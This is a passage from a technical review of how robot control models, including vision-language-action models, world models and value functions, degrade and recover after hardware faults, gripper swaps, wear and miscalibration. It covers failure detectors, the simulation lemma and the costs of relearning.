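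Two corrections partly restored performance after the gripper was changed. One digitally replaces the new gripper in the wrist image with the old one. The other moves the wrist camera towards the fingers, aligns the hand's starting position and rescales the reported gripper opening. Changing the image raised X-VLA with the PGC-50-35 gripper from 0 to 75 successes in 100, and π0.5 with the 2FG7 gripper from 1 to 39. Adjusting the setup raised GR00T with the 2FG7 from 17 to 65. All three results remained below the 85 to 96 successes the models achieved with the original gripper.

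In the first round, the appearance and physics test identified the better correction for all 12 combinations of model and gripper. When the researchers repeated four of them, the diagnosis reversed for one, although the same correction still worked better. They recommend trying both corrections directly. Changing the image would be harder on a real robot because it requires the gripper's exact outline and the depth of the scene behind it, both of which the simulator supplied.

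### A check based on still images

The researchers also looked for a way to predict trouble before the robot moves. A VLA's vision encoder converts each image into a list of numbers, f. They compared the first image from the new setup with the matching image from the original one and averaged over 20 episodes:

shift = average of [1 − cos(f_new, f_old)].

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so identical images give a shift of 0.

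A larger shift in the wrist image generally meant a larger drop in success. The rank correlation was −0.76 for X-VLA over 63 setups, and between −0.54 and −0.61 for π0.5, GR00T and τ₀-VLA over 49 to 54 setups each. For OpenVLA, which has only the external image, it was 0.02. The shift also correctly indicated which camera's view had changed in 73% to 88% of cases. But it poorly predicted whether a particular setup would fail. For π0.5, its predictions were correct for 76% of setups, while always predicting the more common outcome would have been correct for 91%.

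The check missed failures caused by the gripper's physics. For GR00T, combining the 2FG7's physics with the old gripper's appearance produced a shift of 0.002, and a different arm produced 0.004. But the model succeeded in 27 of 120 episodes with the changed physics, compared with 99 with the different arm. For τ₀-VLA, the two changes also produced shifts close to each other (0.029 and 0.020), but the model succeeded in 15 episodes with the changed physics and 98 with the different arm.

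A weak motor would be just as hard to detect, because an image shows where the arm and objects are, not how strong the motors are. Suppose each command should move the hand 5 mm, but a weak motor moves it only 2.5 mm. The first image is identical to a healthy robot's. After ten commands the hand is 25 mm behind, but the image still looks normal, because a healthy hand would have been in the same place after five commands. Only a monitor that also uses the commands or the timing can detect that the hand is behind. A monitor that uses only images may not detect the fault until the gripper closes on air.

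For the same reason, training on more varied images doesn't protect a model from these faults. Cui and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, with a copy trained on altered images. When the external camera was rotated, the extra training raised the success rate from 70.1% to 86.7%. When the command frame was rotated, which leaves the images unchanged, the copy succeeded in 66.3% of trials and the original in 67.3%.

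### Joint faults, wear and miscalibration

Other experiments from 2026 tested VLAs on faults directly. The table shows success rates by joint for two models on the same type of simulated arm. Jo and colleagues locked one joint at a time and ran 2,000 episodes per joint. In *Health-Conditioned Vision-Language-Action Models for Malfunction-Aware Robot Control*, Arslan and Erkent (2026) cut one joint's strength and range to 30% and ran 40 episodes per joint.

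| Joint | π0.5, joint locked | VLA-Adapter, joint at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 57.4% | 97.5% |
| Shoulder | 0% | 0% |
| Upper arm | 37.5% | 87.5% |
| Elbow | 5.1% | 0% |
| Forearm | 85.2% | 97.5% |
| Wrist | 86.9% | 65.0% |
| Hand | 66.7% | 90.0% |

The shoulder and elbow do most of the reaching and lifting, and some tasks may be impossible without them. An average over all joints is therefore a poor predictor of how a particular fault will affect the robot.

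Jo and colleagues trained a network to recognise the faulty joint from recent joint movements, froze it, and trained a second network to correct the VLA's commands. This raised π0.5's average from 48.4% to 55.2% with a locked joint, and from 55.1% to 59.2% with heavy friction, which was not in the training. A classical method that was told which joint had failed scored only 46.8% with locked joints, so this information was not enough by itself.

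Arslan and Erkent retrained VLA-Adapter with each joint's condition as an extra input. With the shoulder at 70% strength and range, success rose from 45% to 89%, but at 30% it reached only 2%. The retrained model also did worse with a weak base joint, falling from 97.5% to 72% at the same severity. They trained on only 178 episodes, so more data might reduce this loss.

In Cui and colleagues' tests of miscalibration, the effect of a faulty sensor depended on which part of the system received its readings. Adding noise to the hand position reported to the models had almost no effect on success rates. When the motor controller received the same kind of noise, an error of 2 cm cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 96% to 47%. Worn or oversized gripper pads had a smaller effect, lowering π0.5's success rate from 96.9% to 88.9% on average.

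Gradual wear can be as harmful as a locked joint. Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors*, simulated seven combinations of friction, loose gears, flexible joints and heavy loads. On average, π0.5's success rate fell from 97.0% to 49.1%. Their remedy measures the difference between the commanded and actual movement and uses it to retrain a small add-on to the model while the robot works. This raised success only to 56.6% in simulation, but on two real arms it raised success from 43% to 76% and from 43% to 74%. Each figure covers 100 episodes.

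One of those arms was new and the other had been used for a year, but their movements differed from the commands by similar amounts, 32.9% and 35.0%. Evidence on ageing is mixed. *AutoEval* (2025) reports that OpenVLA succeeded in 91 and 87 of 150 attempts on real arms in tests more than two months apart, on a system that limited joint forces and let the motors rest. But Sagar and Senanayake cite a sharp drop in OpenVLA-OFT's success on a two-armed robot within weeks, which its developers attributed to worn joints.

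### Failure detectors on faulty hardware

Tests of failure detectors have mostly varied the task or the images. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a detector that reads a VLA's internal activity. On unseen tasks, its stated limits on missed failures and false alarms held in up to 86% of runs. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) tested warning signals for OpenVLA failures under visual changes. Neither kind of test shows how well a detector would respond to a weak motor.

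*SPINDLE* (Mohsen, Elkaffash and colleagues, 2026) came closer. It tested *VLA-Corrector* (2026), which predicts how the encoded image should change and has the VLA replan when the actual image keeps deviating from the prediction. Its own method, also called SPINDLE, uses a frozen model of the healthy robot's motion to predict the hand's next position, then adds a correction for any shortfall to the next command. The table gives success rates over 300 simulated episodes.

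| Fault | No correction | VLA-Corrector | SPINDLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint commands at half strength | 37.0% | 44.0% | 63.7% |
| Brief friction in all joints | 35.7% | 48.0% | 64.7% |
| Lasting friction in all joints | 0.0% | 0.3% | 18.3% |

VLA-Corrector may have detected the faults despite these results. At half strength, the reported figures imply about seven plan requests per episode, compared with five without VLA-Corrector. The same weak joints still have to carry out any new plan, so even a correct alarm might not have saved the task. A fair test of detection would measure how soon alarms followed a fault and how often they occurred on a healthy arm.

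SPINDLE slightly reduced π0.5's success rate on a healthy arm, from 92.0% to 88.7%. On a real, low-cost arm without deliberate faults, it raised successes from 54 to 66 in 120 attempts.

Monitors that use commands or joint readings might detect a weak motor sooner than those that use only images. *ActProbe* (2026) checks whether successive chunks of commands agree. If the old chunk has the gripper closing on the bowl while the new one has it still reaching, the hand has probably fallen behind. In one case in *ReAP* (2026), a gripper rotated too far and only the component that considered the planned action raised an alarm. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) found that joint readings clearly revealed a change in an arm's load, but it attributes this clarity to the simulation's lack of realistic sensor noise.

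### Swapped hardware and broken hardware

Testing a model on swapped hardware only partly shows how it would handle a fault. Replacing the arm is especially misleading because every joint of the new arm works. π0.5 kept 81% of its successes with the UR5e, but only about half when one joint of its original arm was locked.

Halving the controller gain is closer to a weak motor, but it shrinks every hand movement equally, while the effect of one weak joint depends on the arm's posture. For example, the elbow might produce all of a forward movement in one posture and none of it in another. If the elbow drops to half strength, calibrating in the first posture would double the forward commands, and the hand would then move twice as far as it should in the second. Lee and colleagues saw a fixed correction fail in a similar way. When they subtracted the average recent error from the next commands,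 the success rate of π0, an earlier version of π0.5, fell from 41.7% to 23.6%.

A laboratory also knows when it has changed a gripper and can calibrate before starting work. A joint can fail during a task, so the system first has to detect the fault, for example from a rise in prediction error. If the arm is holding a cup at the time, six test movements may not be safe.

The swaps are much better evidence about repairs. If a technician fits a different gripper or bolts the arm back at a slight angle, the robot may fail at most of its tasks even if every motor works.

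## Why the auxiliary models failed, and when they did not

Some frozen auxiliary models stayed useful after a fault, so freezing alone did not make a model fail. Some networks that kept learning also hindered the robot. The table compares nine systems.

| Auxiliary model | What it predicts | Depends on the dynamics? | Frozen after the fault? | How researchers made the fault | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
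| Retrieval network (two-joint arm) | The previous state | Yes | Unclear in the baseline; no with joint training | Simulated | Joint training scored higher after both faults, but also on the healthy arm |
| Value functions of PPO and SAC | Future return | Yes | No | Simulated | Keeping PPO's old networks helped on the Ant but hurt on an arm with a frozen sensor |
| Adaptation module or fault estimator (quadrupeds) | The body's present condition | Yes, but trained on many bodies | Yes | Simulated, software and physical | Worked mainly on faults similar to those in training |
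| LocoFormer's memory, in place of a separate model | No explicit prediction | Yes, through recent motion | Parameters yes, memory no | Software and physical | Real robots walked with a locked knee and without lower legs, but without success counts |
| Gait map (hexapod) | The speed of each gait | Yes | Map yes, corrections no | Mostly physical | Usually found a usable gait in about a minute |
| World model | Future states, sometimes rewards | Yes | Partly or not at all | Mostly simulated; one robot lost a leg | Often recovered, less reliably when other frozen parts no longer fitted |
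| Healthy motion used as a target | Where a healthy robot would move | Yes, on the healthy robot's | Yes | Simulated | Helped with moderately weak motors, less with severe faults |
| Aerodynamic model (aircraft and drones) | Forces from the air | Yes | Partly | Software, in real flight | Handled wind well, but a dead outer motor needed separate diagnosis |
| Image encoder used as a check (VLAs) | How unfamiliar the view is | No | Yes | Simulated hardware swaps | Detected changed views but missed changed gripper physics |

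These experiments used different robots, faults and baselines, so the table can't rank the methods. But nearly all the models, including those that worked, depend on the dynamics, so how a controller uses their predictions must also matter.

### Five ways to fail

- The relation that the model predicts has changed. The retrieval network, for example, still subtracts a healthy motor's movement when the motor is weak.
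- The inputs don't reveal the fault, as when the image check for VLAs missed a change in the gripper's physics.
- The model has no code or basis function for the fault, as with Neural-Fly's wind patterns, which can't represent the torque left by a dead rotor.
- The controller acts on an error and takes the robot into states where the model is worse. This may be why a DreamerV3 model trained in simulation drove a real Duckiebot off the track on every attempt.
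- A planner picks the actions that the model overrates, as when a frozen value function favours a fast stride that ends in a fall.

To explain the Duckiebot result, Lanier and colleagues suspect that the model's recurrent memory received sequences unlike those in its training. The robot had no deliberate fault in that test.

These failures need different remedies. A joint sensor can reveal a weak motor that a camera misses, but it won't correct a model that still predicts motion at full strength. New data can correct those predictions, but not if the model lacks a term for the force that has changed. One fault can also cause several of these failures one after another, as when a weak knee makes the robot stumble into an unfamiliar posture.

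### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma limits how much an imperfect model can misjudge a policy's value. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh on efficient exploration. In the form used here, it assumes that:

- the model and the robot have the same states, actions and rewards, and every reward lies between 0 and 1;
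- the same policy runs in both, with the same discount factor γ below 1;
- in every state, the model's probabilities for the next state differ from the real ones by at most δ in total variation.

Total variation is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the model predicts that a robot will certainly stay upright, but the robot falls 1% of the time, the total variation is 0.01.

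Let V be the policy's value on the robot and V̂ its value in the model. Then, in every state s,

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)².

To derive this, let P be the real probabilities of the next states and P̂ the model's. The immediate rewards cancel, which leaves

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ·Σ(P − P̂)V + γ·ΣP̂(V − V̂),

where both sums run over the next states. V lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so moving a share δ of the probability can change its average by at most δ/(1 − γ). The second sum can't exceed Δ, the largest value error in any state. Therefore

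Δ ≤ γδ/(1 − γ) + γΔ,

and solving for Δ gives the lemma.

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01/0.01² = 99. The highest possible value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing about a model with only 1% error per step.

The lemma overstates the problem because it adds a full new error at every step, even for futures in which the model and the robot have already diverged. Lobel and Parr instead track the share of probability on which the two still agree, which is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps. This gives a lower limit:

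1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)) ≈ 49.7.

No general limit can be lower, because a simple example reaches it. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step while upright and can't get up after a fall. The healthy robot's model predicts that it will never fall, which gives a value of 100. The damaged robot has a 1% chance of falling at each step, so the true value is about 50.3. The predicted value is about twice the true one, even though the model predicts the next state correctly 99% of the time. At 50 decisions a second, the damaged robot would fall after about two seconds on average, so a small error per step can mean a serious fault.

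Choosing a policy with the model can double the loss, because the model's estimate may be too low for the best policy and too high for the chosen one. Lobel and Parr's limit then rises to about 99.5 out of 100.

### When a planner exploits the errors

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real ranking is the reverse. The paper proves that such reversals are almost unavoidable in systems with finitely many states and actions. They occur unless the model's ranking matches the real one exactly or every policy is tied in one of the two rankings. This holds even among nearly optimal policies.

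Many reversals may be too small to matter, so the paper also calculates how far ahead a planner can look without risking a large one. With δ = 0.01 and a horizon of at most 11 steps, one policy cannot beat another by more than 1 point in the model and lose to it by more than 1 point in reality. The horizon is defined as 1/(1 − γ), so 11 steps correspond to γ ≈ 0.91 and last 0.22 seconds at 50 decisions a second.

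Searching through many plans makes a model's errors more harmful. Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good plans, and the model's errors are random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The plan that looks best will be overrated by about 2.5 points on average. With 1,000 plans, this rises to about 3.2, so searching more can make the result more misleading. A hardware fault adds systematic errors, since the model may overrate every plan that relies on the weak knee.

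A controller can exploit a learned model's errors even when the robot has no hardware fault. *World Models* (2018) warned that a controller trained inside a learned model could find behaviour that looks good only because the model is wrong outside its training data. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021), a planner meant to catch a ball in a cup sometimes tried to push the ball through the bottom of the cup. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), one model predicted that a cube would attach to a robot arm that had failed to grasp it.

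That paper's remedy was to run the planner, fine-tune the world model on the results, including the failures, and retrain the planner. On the harder tasks, success rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one world model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. The same approach could help after a fault, but the robot would have to carry out bad plans to collect the data. A fault also makes the old model wrong in familiar states, so keeping the planner close to its training data would not be enough.

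### Why practice is often better than the bound

The lemma allows the largest error to occur in every state, but a policy visits only some of them. The version in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses the average error over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model:

|V − V̂| ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ)² × average total variation.

If an error of 0.01 affects only 1% of those visits, the average error is 0.0001 and the limit falls to about 2 out of 100. This helps explain why a gait that hardly uses a damaged leg may perform almost as the old model predicted.

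Planners also tend to predict only a short way ahead. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), some methods look less than ten steps ahead because errors compound. Over ten undiscounted steps, an error of 0.01 per step can change the total reward by at most 0.44 out of 10. The robot can then measure its state and plan again, which stops the errors from accumulating. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a simulated swing-up task, and suggests that its short horizon and constant replanning probably explain this. A planner that adds a frozen value function at the end of each plan loses part of this protection.

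Errors can also cancel out. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) writes the total value error as a discounted sum of one-step errors, which may be positive or negative. The bound ignores their signs. After a fault, though, most errors may have the same sign, because a model of a healthy robot will usually overestimate what a damaged one can do.

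Finally, total variation can exaggerate small errors in a robot model. If the model predicts that a joint will move exactly 0.100 radians and it moves exactly 0.099, the two distributions don't overlap, so their total variation is 1, the maximum, even though the error may be harmless. The lemma can therefore give a useless bound for an excellent model. The survey adds that the largest error over all states and actions is hard to measure, so engineers rarely know δ.

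### More data or more varied data

Collecting more data before a fault can't correct the prediction errors that arise when the fault changes how the robot responds to commands. Suppose a command moves a healthy knee by 0.20 radians, with random variation of 0.02. A model can estimate the average movement to within about 0.002 radians from 100 recordings, and to within about 0.0002 from 10,000. If the motor then weakens and the same command moves the knee only 0.05 radians, both estimates are wrong by about 0.15.

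More data from undamaged robots does help when the inputs are unfamiliar but their relation to the robot's motion is unchanged. If someone pushes an undamaged robot into a deep crouch, a model trained on more crouches should predict its motion better.

Training on recordings from many different bodies can help a model handle a fault, but only if the model can tell the bodies apart, as adaptation modules do from recent motion. Such a model can learn that if a knee has just moved a quarter as far as usual, it will probably move that far next time too. This rule still holds after a fault, so the fault is only a new input to a rule the model has already learned.

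Training still has to include bodies that respond in a similar way. Jayasinghe and colleagues argue that fault estimators work when a few identifiable numbers can describe the fault and training has covered it well, but that these conditions often don't hold for walking robots, whose faults may be local, brief or hard to describe with parameters. In a further simulation, they let the robot run normally and then introduced a structural disturbance outside the training range. The policy trained with faults and the one with a fault estimator both failed, while their online correction recovered a substantial part of the normal performance. This is one demonstration, and the group was testing its own method, but it shows a limit of varied training.

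### Offline checks and closed-loop trials

An offline check compares a model's outputs with recorded data. If the recordings come from a healthy robot, a good score doesn't show whether the model fits the damaged robot. Even recordings made after the fault include only the states that the recording policy reached, and a different policy may reach others.

An average error also does not show whether the errors accumulate. Suppose two models each mispredict a hand's movement by 1 mm per step. The first errs to the left or right at random, while the second always errs to the left. After 100 steps without correction, the first is typically about 1 cm off and the second is 10 cm off, although their offline scores are the same.

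*Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (Jia, 2026) describes a compressed robot policy that reached 99.6% and 100% of the original's performance on two offline measures but succeeded in none of 72 simulated trials, while the original succeeded in 40. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* similarly concludes that how well a model fits its data is not the main indicator of how well a planner will perform with it.

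Closed-loop trials, in which the policy's actions determine what it encounters next, are the better test, but they need consistent software settings. Hwang and colleagues tried 64 combinations of eight settings, including image compression and the number of commands executed before the next image. The success rate of the same X-VLA checkpoint ranged from 46.7% to 97.5%, a difference as large as many hardware faults cause.

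Closed-loop trials also don't show why a robot failed. If it falls, its world model may have predicted badly, its value function may have favoured a dangerous plan, or the task may have become impossible. Measuring each model's error offline, on data from the damaged robot, would help separate these causes, though it is a poor basis for deciding that the robot is ready to use.

### Simulated, software and physical faults

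Simulation lets researchers repeat a fault thousands of times at the same severity, so it is the best way to compare methods and find out why one works. But its results depend on how well the simulator represents friction, contacts and motors.

Testing a software fault on a real robot includes real contacts, delays and sensor noise, and researchers can impose the fault in mid-stride and remove it again. However, the fault usually changes only the commands. If a program sets a knee's torque to zero, the leg keeps its shape and its angle sensor still works, whereas a collision that breaks the motor might also bend the leg or disconnect the sensor. Software faults may therefore make diagnosis look easier than it would be after an accident. But they aren't always the easier test. On the Unitree A1, the controller trained without locked joints lasted much longer with a bracket on the robot's calf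 than with the software lock.

Experiments with physical damage give the most direct evidence, but there were few of them. The clearest examples are the hexapod and the millirobot with missing legs and the LocoFormer robot with shortened ones. The hexapod evidence is the strongest because it covers 40 runs per condition. These tests mostly involve clean, lasting damage, so they provide little evidence about a motor that overheats and recovers or a cable that works intermittently.

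Several other physical tests, such as those with socks on the model car's wheels and Teflon under the quadruped, changed the robot's grip instead of breaking a part.

### What kept models useful

Some models stay correct because their output doesn't depend on the dynamics. For example, a formula that calculates a hand's position from the joint angles still works when a motor weakens, because the arm's links keep their lengths. It fails if a link bends. A VLA's image encoder also stays valid when a motor weakens. Because these models don't depend on the dynamics, they can't be used to detect that the dynamics have changed.

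A robot can still use an inaccurate model to choose what to try, as long as it tests each choice. The hexapod does this with its gait map. *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (2020) describes a planner, CMAX, that leaves a wrong model unchanged. When an action's outcome differs from the prediction, CMAX penalizes that combination of state and action so that later plans avoid it. The paper proves that the robot will complete its task under certain assumptions. In practice, the robot needs another way to do the task. A quadruped might plan around one weak knee, but not if every possible step depended on it.

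Online correction is a better choice when the robot can't avoid using the changed part. It also works for repairs and replacements. *Self-Calibrating Vision-Agent-Action* tested a system over 360 episodes with new grippers, rotated bases or both, sometimes along with other changes. The system succeeded in 74% of episodes with calibration and 64% without it, while X-VLA, the strongest released VLA in the comparison, succeeded in 21%. Most of the advantage over X-VLA therefore came from parts of the system other than calibration.

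Broad training, as in LocoFormer, avoids the delay of relearning parameters, so it suits sudden faults that resemble the robot bodies used in training. Online correction can in principle handle faults absent from training. A broadly trained policy could also keep the robot upright while another program collects data for an online correction.

### The costs of relearning

In simulation, relearning with PPO or SAC restored nearly normal performance within minutes on simple robots but took days on complex ones (Schoepp, Taghian and colleagues, 2024, *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms*). Relearning with a world model took only minutes on the simulated ANYmal and the model car.

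Even a few minutes of learning can be dangerous. Domberg and Schildbach point out that a robot using reinforcement learning has to make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it. ANYmal needed about 5,000 steps. If a robot had a 1% chance of falling at each step, and someone stood it up each time, it would fall about 50 times. A heavy robot could break something else long before it recovered.

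How much risk is acceptable depends on where the robot works. Domberg and Schildbach suggest that a factory inspection robot might adapt only until it can reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic, while a rover on another planet has to keep trying. The fleet of two-armed robots had operators standing by, and its median hardware fault lasted about as long as the model car took to adapt. Where people are nearby, asking for help may be as quick as relearning, and safer.

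Relearning can also erase skills, especially when the program discards old experience, as Domberg and Schildbach's does. After a repair, the robot may need its old behaviour again. Saving a copy of the original networks is an easy way to keep that behaviour, provided that the repair restores the original body. The copy doesn't protect skills that the damaged robot needs but isn't practising, so a quadruped that relearns only to walk forwards may become worse at turning.

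Changing less of the model can limit forgetting. *Learning Task-Invariant Properties via Dreamer* (2026) reports that retraining a whole world model on scarce real data often works poorly. Its method freezes the recurrent part and trains the rest on a mixture of old and new data. But after a severe fault, old data can slow learning. Schoepp and colleagues found that, with SAC on the Ant, keeping the replay buffer helped early learning when the old experience matched the damaged robot's dynamics and harmed it when it did not.
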